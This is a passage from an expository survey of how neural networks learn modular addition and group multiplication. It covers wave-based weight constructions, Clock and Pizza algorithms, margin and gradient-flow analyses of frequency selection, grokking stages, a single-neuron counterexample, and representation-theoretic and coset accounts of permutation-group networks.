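½cos(θ(x + y − z)) + ½cos(θ(x + y + z) + 2α + 2β)

The phases have vanished from the first half of this expression, which is the wave that the network needs. They vanish only because the output phase equals α + β. Multiplying out the rest of the activation in the same way gives nine waves in total:

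| Wave | Size | Phase | Phase if α = β = φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ(x + y − z) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| θ(x + y + z) | 1/2 | 2α + 2β | 4φ |
| θ(x − y − z) | 1/2 | −2β | −2φ |
| θ(x − y + z) | 1/2 | 2α | 2φ |
| θ(2x − z) | 1/4 | α − β | 0 |
| θ(2x + z) | 1/4 | 3α + β | 4φ |
| θ(2y − z) | 1/4 | β − α | 0 |
| θ(2y + z) | 1/4 | α + 3β | 4φ |
| θz | 1 | α + β | 2φ |

With independent random phases, every wave except the useful one, θ(x + y − z), is as likely to be positive as negative in any given neuron. When many neurons of the same frequency are added together, the useful wave grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the others grow only with its square root. With 100 neurons, the useful wave peaks at 50, while each other wave of size 1/2 typically comes to about 3.5.

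The last step is to add cos(θ(x + y − z)) over all the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2, where p is odd. Every cosine is 1 at the right answer. For example, if p = 7, x = 5 and y = 4, the right answer is 2, and the three frequencies give it 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. They give the wrong answer 3 a total of 0.62 − 0.22 − 0.90 = −1/2. Every other wrong answer also gets −1/2, because its cosines are the same three numbers in some order.

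For any odd p, the right answer gets (p − 1)/2 and every wrong one gets −1/2. For a wrong answer, the cosines for k from 0 to p − 1 add up to 0 because they come from evenly spaced points on a circle. The term for k = 0 is 1, so the other terms add up to −1. The frequencies k and p − k give equal cosines, so the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 account for half of that sum, or −1/2.

Gromov then trained networks modulo 97 and found approximately the same weights, with the same waves and with output phases close to the sums of the input phases. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, since training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones do. The formula gives weights that work without training, but it doesn't predict the phases that a particular training run will produce.

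Some trained networks also match this algorithm less closely. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, trained similar networks modulo 27 and found some neurons whose weights did not form regular waves, although the networks still generalised to unseen pairs.

### Phase symmetry and the flawed indicator

Gromov's derivation requires a squaring activation. The same weights also work with ReLU if the hidden layer is wide enough, but Gromov could show this only by experiment. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what ReLU networks learn. Its main example is a network with 512 hidden neurons, trained on all 529 input pairs to add modulo 23. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron's output phase was twice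 its input phase.

This doubling is a special case of Gromov's rule. The network in He et al. uses the same weights for x and y, so each neuron has only one input phase φ, and α + β becomes 2φ. Within each frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle, and all the neurons had weights of about the same size.

For this even spread, He and colleagues use the term phase symmetry, and they describe its effect as a majority vote. If the activation function is squaring, a neuron's signal is never negative, and its output weights are fixed, so the neuron favours the same answers whatever x and y are. The inputs determine only how strongly. Suppose three neurons of frequency 1 have phases of 0°, 120° and 240°, and p is 7. Their output weights peak at 0°, 120° and 240° on the clock face. For x = 5 and y = 4, the strengths of their signals are 1.26, 3.17 and 0.43. Adding three arrows with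 those directions and lengths gives an arrow at 102.9°, where none of the three neurons points. On a seven-hour clock, this is the position of 2, the right answer.

The cancellation is incomplete, however. The last column of the table shows that when both inputs share a phase, the waves θ(2x − z) and θ(2y − z) lose their phases too. No spread of phases can cancel them. Adding up all the frequencies therefore produces a high peak at x + y and two lower, false peaks at 2x and 2y. In the example with p = 7, the average score per neuron, added over the three frequencies, is:

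| Candidate answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 (the right answer) | 1.25 |
| 3 (equal to 2x mod 7) | 0.375 |
| 1 (equal to 2y mod 7) | 0.375 |
| 0, 4, 5 or 6 | −0.5 |

An indicator function is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. He and colleagues call the network's function a flawed indicator because it also has false peaks at wrong answers. These do not cause mistakes. On this scale, the peak at the right answer is p/8 higher than the false peaks whenever x and y differ, and all three peaks coincide when x and y are equal. Larger weights widen the gap until the network assigns nearly all the probability to the right answer.

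The proof assumes squaring and an exactly balanced set of neurons, whereas the trained network used ReLU and was only roughly balanced. To justify applying the proof to this network, He and colleagues replaced its activation function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and eˣ, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x and x³. The result depends on the activation function's even part, which is the same for x and −x. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and phase symmetry cancels the contribution of x, leaving the absolute value. Salah and Yevick had also found that networks trained with x³ fail to generalise, while those trained with |x³| succeed.

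He and colleagues also tested whether the variety of frequencies and phases matters. They built networks by hand, each with 128 neurons and weights of the same fixed size. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and almost zero with all 11. Using all the frequencies but restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than guessing.

### Clock and Pizza

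Three years earlier, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) had described the weakness behind the false peaks geometrically. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that there were two methods. They named Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock, because it multiplies coordinates to find the point on the circle for x + y. The other method, the Pizza, averages the points for x and y, which gives a point inside the circle.

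The average lies in the direction halfway between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is in the direction of 2 o'clock, and their sum is 4. But 8 and 8 also add up to 4, and their midpoint is at 8 o'clock, on the opposite side. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on a line through the centre, so the network has to treat opposite directions alike. It can do this with absolute values, which pairs of ReLU neurons can compute. Since |cos(t)| − |sin(t)| is close to cos(2t), absolute values can also double the halfway angle to give the angle of the sum.

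The two methods give a candidate answer z different scores:

Clock: cos(θ(x + y − z))

Pizza: |cos(θ(x − y)/2)| · cos(θ(x + y − z))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If x and y are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum is. For example, modulo 12, 3 and 9 add up to 0 while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. With a squaring activation, the factor becomes cos²(θ(x − y)/2), and multiplying this out produces exactly the false peaks that He and colleagues found.

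Using several frequencies mostly solves the problem, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles stayed at 100%. On single circles of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

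The method a network learned depended on its attention. Zhong and colleagues restricted attention to averaging its inputs, then gradually restored its ability to respond to them. As they did, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched only when more of that ability was restored.

Many of their networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. The embeddings of the others formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. The circle is therefore more typical of the networks researchers usually analyse than of all networks that solve the task, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

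### One algorithm or several

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock does not arise in practice. They grouped each network's hidden neurons by frequency and examined the combined signal entering each group. If attention had already multiplied the coordinates, this signal would form a circle. In Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network, it formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza network. Across 703 trained networks, the two kinds of transformer had nearly the same distribution of phases.

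They also proved that the signals form a disc if a neuron's two input phases are equal, and a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) if the phases are independent. Networks that add the two embeddings before the hidden layer learn the disc, and networks that keep them separate learn the torus. The disc corresponds to the last column of the earlier table, which has false peaks, and the torus to Gromov's independent phases, which have none. A linear projection turns the torus into a disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the two as versions of one solution.

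If they are right, the ReLU neurons do most of the multiplying that Nanda and colleagues had divided between attention and the hidden layer. This does not contradict Zhong and colleagues' measurements of the final scores, in which the right answer's score depended much less on the distance between x and y in their Clock network than in their Pizza network. Networks that start from the same shape can evidently still end with different patterns of scores.

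McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already tried to unite the variants at a higher level. They modeled the shared algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two sets share only one number in that range.

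If a wave's frequency divides the modulus p, the wave can pick out a coset exactly. With p = 66, for example, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value at all numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 6. With p = 67, no wave repeats like this, but a neuron of frequency 11 is still active only for numbers near the peaks of its wave. McCracken and colleagues call the set of these numbers an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and adding the scores finds the number that lies in all of them.

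The account predicts that a network needs only about log p frequencies to separate the right answer clearly from the rest. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this logarithmic growth for transformers and for plain networks with trained embeddings or extra layers. Plain networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding instead learn all of the roughly p/2 frequencies. This explains why Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies for p = 113 while He and colleagues found all 11 for p = 23. McCracken and colleagues don't know why the number drops, or how many neurons each frequency requires.

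Whether there is one algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. Networks that use waves all seem to add up scores that peak at x + y, but they differ in their frequencies, their phases and whether the scores weaken for opposite inputs. The abstract algorithm covers all these variants because it leaves those details open. For the same reason, it cannot predict which pairs a damaged network will get wrong, whereas the Pizza formula can. Accuracy tests don't distinguish the variants, because fully trained networks of every kind give the same answers.

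### Multiplication and polynomials

Gromov's formula extends to other tasks with small changes. For x² + y² mod p, x² replaces x and y² replaces y in the input waves, and the output weights stay the same. The same method works for any function of x plus any function of y. If the task then applies another function to the sum, the output waves have to use that function's inverse. This is simple when each result comes from only one sum, but for (x + y)², two different sums can give the same result. Gromov's formula uses only one of the two square roots, so its accuracy is about 50%. Giving each output the waves for both roots would fix this.

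*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) supplied the formula for multiplication that Gromov lacked in 2023. It uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which is every number except 0. The product of 4 and 5 is 3⁴ × 3⁵ = 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6. In general, multiplication modulo a prime p is addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers in a different order, except that 0 needs its own neuron. The weights of networks trained to multiply modulo 97 looked irregular until the researchers put the numbers in order of their exponents, which revealed waves.

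The same paper gives weights for adding more than two numbers. To add S numbers, the activation function raises its input to the power S, which produces a term containing all of them. Raising to this power also produces many more unwanted terms that must cancel, so the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with S.

A deeper network can combine these parts to compute any polynomial in x and y. One block, with weights written down rather than trained, computes each product, a further step sharpens the result into a clear answer, and another block adds the answers together. But training standard networks on the same polynomials often fails. The paper's hypothesis is that training succeeds when the task has the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)). Multiplication has this form because logarithms turn products into sums. The experiments support the hypothesis, but nobody has proved it.

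Gromov's experiments included two polynomials that don't have this form. On x² + xy + y², a trained network reached about 97% accuracy on unseen pairs but did not reach 100% unless it trained on more than 95% of all pairs. On x³ + xy² + y, accuracy on unseen pairs never rose above 1%, even when the network trained on 90% of all pairs. A person can write down weights that compute this polynomial, but training did not find them.

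## Why training finds the modular addition algorithm

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) constructed weights that compute modular addition correctly for every pair of inputs, with each neuron mixing many frequencies. Trained networks with one hidden layer nevertheless tend to end up with a single-frequency wave in each neuron. Some researchers explain this by comparing finished networks and showing that these waves are the best solution by some measure. Others follow the weights during training to see how the waves form.

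### Waves have the largest margin

A network's margin on an input pair is its score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. Its margin on a data set is its smallest margin on any pair in the set. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the margin without changing the method, so Morwani and colleagues compared networks whose weights have the same total size. Like Gromov, they used one hidden layer of squaring neurons without biases. Their data set contained all p² input pairs, where p is an odd prime.

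The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, which is 448 for p = 113. The largest possible margin is then √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)). Every network that reaches this margin has weights that match Gromov's form except in size. Each neuron in such a network has one frequency, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The proof begins with an easier quantity, the average margin, which uses the average wrong score in place of the highest one. Any neuron's weights are a sum of waves. Let a₁, b₁ and c₁ be the sizes of its waves of frequency 1 in the weights from x, from y and to z, and let α₁, β₁ and γ₁ be their phases. With the same notation for the other frequencies, the neuron adds to the average margin an amount proportional to

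a₁b₁c₁cos(α₁ + β₁ − γ₁) + a₂b₂c₂cos(α₂ + β₂ − γ₂) + …

Each cosine is largest when the output phase equals the sum of the input phases. The sum of the products abc is larger when a single frequency is used. For example, if the squares of all the sizes must add up to 3, one frequency with a = b = c = 1 contributes 1. Dividing that 3 equally between two frequencies reduces each size to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, so together they contribute only 0.71.

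The true margin depends on the highest wrong score, which equals the average wrong score only if all the wrong answers tie. They tie only if the network uses every frequency, as in the earlier sum that gave each wrong answer −1/2.

Morwani and colleagues measured the total size of the weights with the L₂,₃ norm, rather than the sum of squares that engineers normally penalise. This norm is the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed lengths, where a neuron's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The cube suits this network because doubling a squaring neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its cubed length by eight. The ratio of a neuron's average margin to its cubed length is therefore the same at any size, so the network can divide the total cubed length among many neurons. With the ordinary norm, one large neuron would have a higher average margin than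 many small ones, but one neuron cannot produce the right answer for all the pairs, so the proof fails.

In experiments, squaring networks trained with the L₂,₃ penalty came close to the predicted margin, and each neuron's input weights had almost all their power at one frequency. In ReLU networks trained with the ordinary penalty, each neuron's strongest frequency had about 90% of the power. The prediction therefore roughly holds even where the theorem doesn't apply. It does not extend to every architecture, since Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of its 56 frequencies.

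The link to training is also incomplete. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues shows that the weights with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest margin as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent might still get stuck before it reaches those weights.

### Frequencies compete inside each neuron

At the start of training, the weights are small and the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. He et al. showed that reducing the ordinary loss at this stage amounts to increasing the average margin, so the sum of products above also describes early training. Each term in the sum involves one neuron and one frequency, so at first every frequency in every neuron grows independently.

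Their network uses the same weights for x and y. Each frequency in a neuron then has an input size a, an output size c and a misalignment D, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. In suitable units of time, gradient flow gives:

da/dt = 2ac·cos(D)

dc/dt = a²·cos(D)

Meanwhile, the phases turn until D reaches 0. The product a²c·sin(D) stays constant, so when a²c has grown eightfold, sin(D) has fallen to an eighth of its starting value. A frequency that starts with D above 90° shrinks at first, because cos(D) is negative, and begins to grow only once D falls below 90°.

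Large waves grow disproportionately fast. Suppose two frequencies start aligned with a = √2·c, so the equations reduce to dc/dt = 2c². If one starts at c = 0.012 and the other at 0.010, the first grows without limit as t approaches 41.7, when the second has reached only 0.06. In a real network, the equations stop applying before then because the weights are no longer small. In the linear networks described earlier, the strongest pattern in the data grew first, but in modular addition all frequencies are equivalent, so which one grows fastest depends on the random starting weights.

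He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism. They proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate. They showed the advantage of a larger starting size only in simulations. Each neuron has its own random start, so a wide network ends up with neurons at every frequency and with phases spread around the circle, as the majority vote requires.

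The proofs assume a squaring activation, which often makes training unstable in practice because a few neurons that are well aligned at initialization outgrow all the others. ReLU networks train more stably, and each of their neurons mostly keeps to one frequency k, with weak components at multiples of k. Gradient descent strengthens only some of these multiples, and its effect on the r-th of those it does strengthen is proportional to 1/r².

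The input encoding can give the frequencies unequal strengths. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) represented each number by a shifted copy of a fixed pattern made of three cosine waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A squaring network trained with this encoding learned the waves in separate steps.

### Cyclic shifts in the training data

He and colleagues start by breaking the weights into waves, which assumes that waves are the right components. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) derives the waves from the training data instead.

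Each value of x has a table of how often each y occurs with each answer z. These tables determine the largest terms in the gradient when the weights are small. In modular addition, z is always x places after y around the cycle. With modulus p = 5 and x = 2, for example, y = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 go with z = 2, 3, 4, 0 and 1. Multiplying a list of five numbers by this table moves each number two places around the cycle and scales them all by the same constant.

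These shifts give the same result in any order, like turns of the clock, so their matrices share a set of eigenvectors. These eigenvectors are the waves. The matrix of the four seasons had the same eigenvectors because it is a sum of shifts. Using the Fourier transform to write the weights in terms of these waves separates the leading terms of the gradient into one independent system for each frequency.

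Gradient terms that involve only x or only y vanish because one input alone gives no information about the answer. The remaining terms depend on the curvature of the activation function at zero. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that networks using tanh, an S-shaped function with no curvature at zero, generalised poorly, while those using squaring or ReLU did well. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it needs a separate argument.

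Their equations include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If a frequency is aligned and its three waves all have size a, the equations reduce to

da/dt = a(Ca − λ)

where λ is the strength of the decay and C is a constant. A wave that starts above λ/C grows, and one that starts below it fades away. Decay therefore sets a threshold, and the random start determines which frequencies in which neurons pass it.

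To test this, Wang and colleagues trained networks modulo 113 on 80% of all pairs, with random labels on a tenth of the training examples. Without weight decay, the networks memorised all the training labels, including the random ones, and got none of the unseen pairs right. With λ = 0.0001, they fitted almost all the training labels and generalised to the unseen pairs. With λ = 0.0005, they still generalised but no longer fitted the random labels, and with λ = 0.001 training failed. Most neurons shrank towards zero, while those that grew were dominated by one frequency.

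Wang and colleagues also ran the simplified equations and full training from the same starting weights, for 50 neurons and p = 7. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of those the equations correctly predicted which of the three possible frequencies it would be. This is a good result for a very small network, but the prediction still requires a step-by-step simulation. They do not claim that the leading terms remain accurate throughout training.

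Starting from the data also allows predictions for other tasks. For exclusive or, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit, the tables share eigenvectors made only of +1s and −1s, up to scale. Networks trained on this task developed weights close to these eigenvectors.

### Grokking in stages

If a network trains on only some of the pairs, its accuracy on the others may stay low long after it has memorised the training examples, and then rise suddenly. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda and colleagues observed it in the transformer they analysed, and identified weight decay and holding out some of the pairs as key conditions.

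He and colleagues followed the process in a ReLU network trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23 with strong weight decay. They divide it into three stages.

| Stage | Main influence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation, to about step 2,200 | Loss | The network fits all the training pairs, and each neuron begins to favour one frequency |
| Fast clean-up, to about step 10,000 | Loss and weight decay | The favoured frequencies grow, the others shrink, and the loss on unseen pairs drops sharply |
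| Slow clean-up | Weight decay | The weights shrink, and accuracy on unseen pairs creeps towards 100% |

At the end of memorisation, accuracy on the held-out pairs was about 70% because the network's architecture treats (x, y) and (y, x) identically. The network answered a held-out pair correctly if it had trained on its reverse, and got all the others wrong. It also memorised unevenly. By step 1,000 it had learned the pairs that appeared in both orders in the training set, while its accuracy on those that appeared in only one order had fallen to zero.

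The delay occurs because reducing the loss acts faster than weight decay. Reducing the loss quickly fits the training pairs and leaves each neuron with a dominant wave plus remnants of other frequencies. These remnants help fit the training pairs but spoil the answers to new ones, and weight decay removes them gradually. By the last stage, the loss is so low that weight decay causes nearly all the remaining change in the weights, so the final improvement is slow. This account describes what He and colleagues measured in their experiment and is not a theorem.

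*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) gives further evidence that the algorithm begins to form during memorisation. Swaroop trained ReLU networks with 256 hidden neurons on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. Their input weights were close to square waves, which switch between a high and a low value, but the phases followed Gromov's rule. When 30% of the training examples had random labels, the networks never generalised, scoring 0.40% on unseen pairs, below the 1% expected from guessing. Replacing each neuron's weights in these networks with ideal waves of the same main frequency and phases, square for the inputs and cosine for the outputs, raised accuracy to 95.8%.

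The replacement adds something the networks lacked by forcing every neuron onto one clean wave. But the frequencies and phases came from the trained weights, and Swaroop applied the procedure to random weights to check that it did not create the structure by itself. Useful features were already present in Swaroop's networks when memorisation ended, whereas some researchers describe grokking as a change from a "lazy" period, in which the network's features barely move, to a "rich" one, in which they form.

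### A neuron that never settles on one frequency

The frequencies a network uses vary with its random start, and Levine lists predicting them, for addition and for other groups, as an open problem. Under Levine's direction, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote up a smaller question about a single ReLU neuron trained by gradient flow on the whole addition table, without weight decay. One neuron cannot solve the task, but it might still settle on one frequency. The question is whether it does so with probability 1, provided that at least one input pair activates it at the start.

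In August 2026, Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that it does not, for any prime p of at least 5. For the pair (x, y), the neuron's signal is ReLU(u(x) + v(y)), and its score for the answer z is this signal times w(z). One start that satisfies Memana's conditions is:

- u(0) = v(0) = 1/2, and every other u and v is −1
- w(0) = −1, and every other w is 0

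Only the pair (0, 0) activates the neuron, since u(x) + v(y) is negative for all the others. The right answer to 0 + 0 is 0, but w(0) is negative, so the neuron lowers the score of the right answer. Gradient flow reduces this error in two ways at once. It lowers the signal s = u(0) + v(0), and it narrows the gap g between the other output weights and w(0). Both s and g start at 1. Apart from a positive factor that the two equations share, they change as follows:

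ds/dt = −2g

dg/dt = −(p/(p − 1))·s

The quantity g² − (p/(2(p − 1)))·s² therefore stays constant during training. For p = 5 it equals 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, so g is still about 0.61 when s reaches 0. The neuron is then inactive for every pair, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change again. Engineers call this a dying ReLU.

In the frozen neuron, each of the three lists of weights has one value at position 0 and another value everywhere else. Subtracting the average from each list leaves a single spike, which contains every frequency in equal amounts. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies therefore has a 2/(p − 1) share of the energy, defined as the sum of the squares of these centred weights. This share is 1/2 for p = 5 and 1/56 for p = 113.

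A random start has zero probability of matching these exact values, but nearby starts also end with a dead neuron whose energy is spread roughly equally over several frequencies. Since a region of starting weights behaves this way, the failure has positive probability.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drafted stronger versions of the result in conversation with Memana, who reviewed and edited them. In one, the neuron stays active and memorises the pair (0, 0). Its weights grow forever, and each frequency's share tends to exactly 2/(p − 1) from a whole region of starting points, so the exactly equal split also has positive probability. Another version doesn't depend on the slope chosen for ReLU at its corner, as the first proof did. The rest show that the failure also occurs with smooth activation functions that are exactly zero for negative inputs, and with gradient descent using a fixed step size,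 where the neuron can die after a single step.

### What still holds for wide networks

Memana's result refutes the claim that training alone almost surely drives any initially active ReLU neuron to a single frequency, but it does not show that such failures are common. All the constructions start with exactly one active pair, whereas a random start activates about half of the pairs on average. With independent Gaussian weights and p = 113, a start with only one active pair requires at least 113 independent sums to be negative, each of which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability of such a start is below one in 10²⁹, although neurons may also fail from other starts.

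The margin theorem is unaffected, because it requires at least 16 neurons even for p = 5 and concerns the best weights rather than those that training reaches. The proofs of frequency competition are also unaffected, because they use squaring neurons, which have no range of inputs where the signal is always zero. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each squaring neuron settles on a single frequency with probability 1, and extends the result to other groups. The proof keeps the length of each list of weights fixed and uses an approximate loss that is accurate while the scores are small.

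A wide network can also tolerate some failed neurons. In Swaroop's networks, a minority of neurons had no clear frequency, and switching them off changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average. Weight decay, which the single-neuron question leaves out, would shrink a dead neuron's weights towards zero.

Memana leaves open what happens with activation functions that are positive everywhere, such as softplus, a smoothed ReLU. The result for gradient descent does not cover training with small random batches or with Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the step size for each weight. None of these theorems proves that a wide ReLU network, trained in the usual way on part of the table, must arrive at the wave solution.

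## Networks that learn the multiplication tables of groups

Adding hours on a clock face is a special case of a task that can be set for any finite group, in which a network receives two elements x and y and tries to output their product xy, which here means "do y, then x". Permutations are a natural next case, because the order of multiplication matters and every finite group is contained in some group of permutations. The group of all permutations of n objects is called Sₙ, so S₃ has 6 elements and S₅ has 120.

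Three objects are in places 1, 2 and 3. Let x swap the objects in places 1 and 2, and let y swap those in places 2 and 3. Doing y and then x moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. Doing x and then y moves the object in place 1 to place 3, the one in 3 to 2, and the one in 2 to 1.

### Matrices that multiply like permutations

If the three places are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a turn by 0°, 120° or 240°, or one of three flips. Each can be described by a 2×2 matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. With one corner on the horizontal axis, the matrix of the swap y has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and the matrix of x has rows (−1/2, √3/2) and (√3/2, 1/2). Multiplying x's matrix by y's, in that order, gives the matrix with rows (−1/2, −√3/2) and (√3/2, −1/2), which is a turn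 by 120°.

A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. For example, the 3×3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates all leave the direction (1, 1, 1) unchanged. They therefore split into a 1×1 part, which is always 1, and the 2×2 triangle matrices. S₃ has three irreducible representations, or irreps:

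- the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything
- the sign, which assigns 1 to turns and −1 to flips
- the standard one, made of the triangle matrices

The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. In the standard irrep, the trace is 2 for the turn by 0°, −1 for the other two turns and 0 for the flips. In every irrep, the element that changes nothing has the largest possible trace. If z⁻¹ is the element that undoes z, then

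tr(ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)) = tr ρ(xyz⁻¹)

is largest when the candidate z equals xy. For the two swaps above, the traces are:

| Candidate z | Trivial | Sign | Standard | Trivial + sign + 2 × standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The turn by 120° (right answer) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Either of the other turns | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Any flip | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The standard irrep is enough to identify the answer, while the sign irrep only shows that it is a turn. The traces of all the irreps, each multiplied by the irrep's dimension, sum to zero for every wrong answer.

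A representation of the cyclic group can turn the number x into a rotation by the angle θx. The trace of a 2×2 rotation matrix is twice the cosine of its angle, so the score becomes 2cos(θ(x + y − z)). Networks use this wave for modular addition, and each frequency corresponds to a different representation.

### Traces or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks literally carry out this calculation by looking up the matrices for x and y, multiplying them in the hidden layer and taking traces in the output layer. In their main network, trained on S₅, the sign and the 4×4 standard irrep accounted for over 99.9% of the input weights. The traces of these two irreps explained 84.8% of the variation in the 120 output scores, and keeping only that part of the scores lowered the loss by 70%.

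The product matrix ρ(xy) accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the neurons assigned to the standard irrep, but removing it raised the loss from nearly zero to 7.55. Removing the parts that depend on x or y alone did not change the loss. Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns in seven groups and two architectures. However, they worked out how ReLU neurons do the multiplication only for 1×1 matrices, where it reduces to multiplying signs.

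Later that year, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that many neurons received only a few distinct values from each input. In one example from S₅, x and y each contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the two contributions cancel if and only if the product sends place 1 to place 5. The permutations that do this form a coset, a shifted copy of the subgroup that leaves one place fixed. A permutation is determined by where it sends each place, so such neurons can solve the task without multiplying matrices.

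Stander and colleagues compared every neuron in 128 networks trained on S₅ with all 156 subgroups of S₅, and did the same for 100 networks trained on S₆. For over 99% of the neurons, the cosets of some subgroup helped explain the neuron's values. When the researchers deleted the remaining neurons from the S₅ networks, 126 of the 128 kept their accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%.

They also tested the mechanism directly. If only the difference between zero and non-zero matters, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The replacement reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of both contributions did no harm, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero.

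Much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence also fits the coset account. The trace of a permutation in the standard irrep is the number of objects it fixes, minus one, so tr ρ(xyz⁻¹) is one less than the number of objects that z and xy send to the same place. A network that counts these agreements therefore produces scores that look like traces. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this link and reported that they could not find the representation matrices in the weights, apart from the sign representation.

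### Nine neurons that fit both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both explanations were incomplete. The matrix account leaves the ReLU step unexplained. The coset account describes when the two inputs cancel, but many choices of weights would produce the same cancellations, and some of them would solve the task badly. It also doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single irrep, since a pattern that is constant on cosets usually mixes several irreps.

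The structure that Wu and colleagues found is small enough to write out for S₃. Give places 1, 2 and 3 the heights 1, 0 and −1, and use one neuron for each pair of a starting place i and a final place j. Its weights are:

- from x: the height of the place that x sends to j
- from y: minus the height of the place to which y sends i
- to z: −1 if z sends i to j, and 1/2 if it doesn't

If the product sends i to j, then y sends i to some place and x sends that place to j. The two heights cancel, so the neuron is inactive. So if the neuron is active, the product does not send i to j, and the neuron lowers the score of every candidate that sends i to j.

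For the two swaps, three of the nine neurons are active. The neuron for 2→2 has activation 2, and those for 2→1 and 3→2 have activation 1. The right answer contains none of these moves, so it gets 2, half of the total activation. The swaps x and y each contain one of the weaker moves and get 0.5, while the other three candidates get −1.

These weights are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed, and come entirely from the standard irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, because each weight is a coordinate of a triangle corner after the matrices have moved it. Wu and colleagues call the corners a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of ρ permute among themselves. They proved that any list of weights that is constant on cosets and uses a single irrep must come from a ρ-set. In S₅, the standard irrep has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced points in four dimensions,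 and using it requires 25 neurons.

The scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the network is equivariant in both inputs, and checking one input pair is enough to check them all. Wu and colleagues used this symmetry to calculate guaranteed minimum accuracies for 100 networks trained on S₅. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of them. Calculating it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to test every pair. Guarantees based on the coset account alone were 0% for every network, although Wu and colleagues note that this may be partly due to how they turned the account into a proof.

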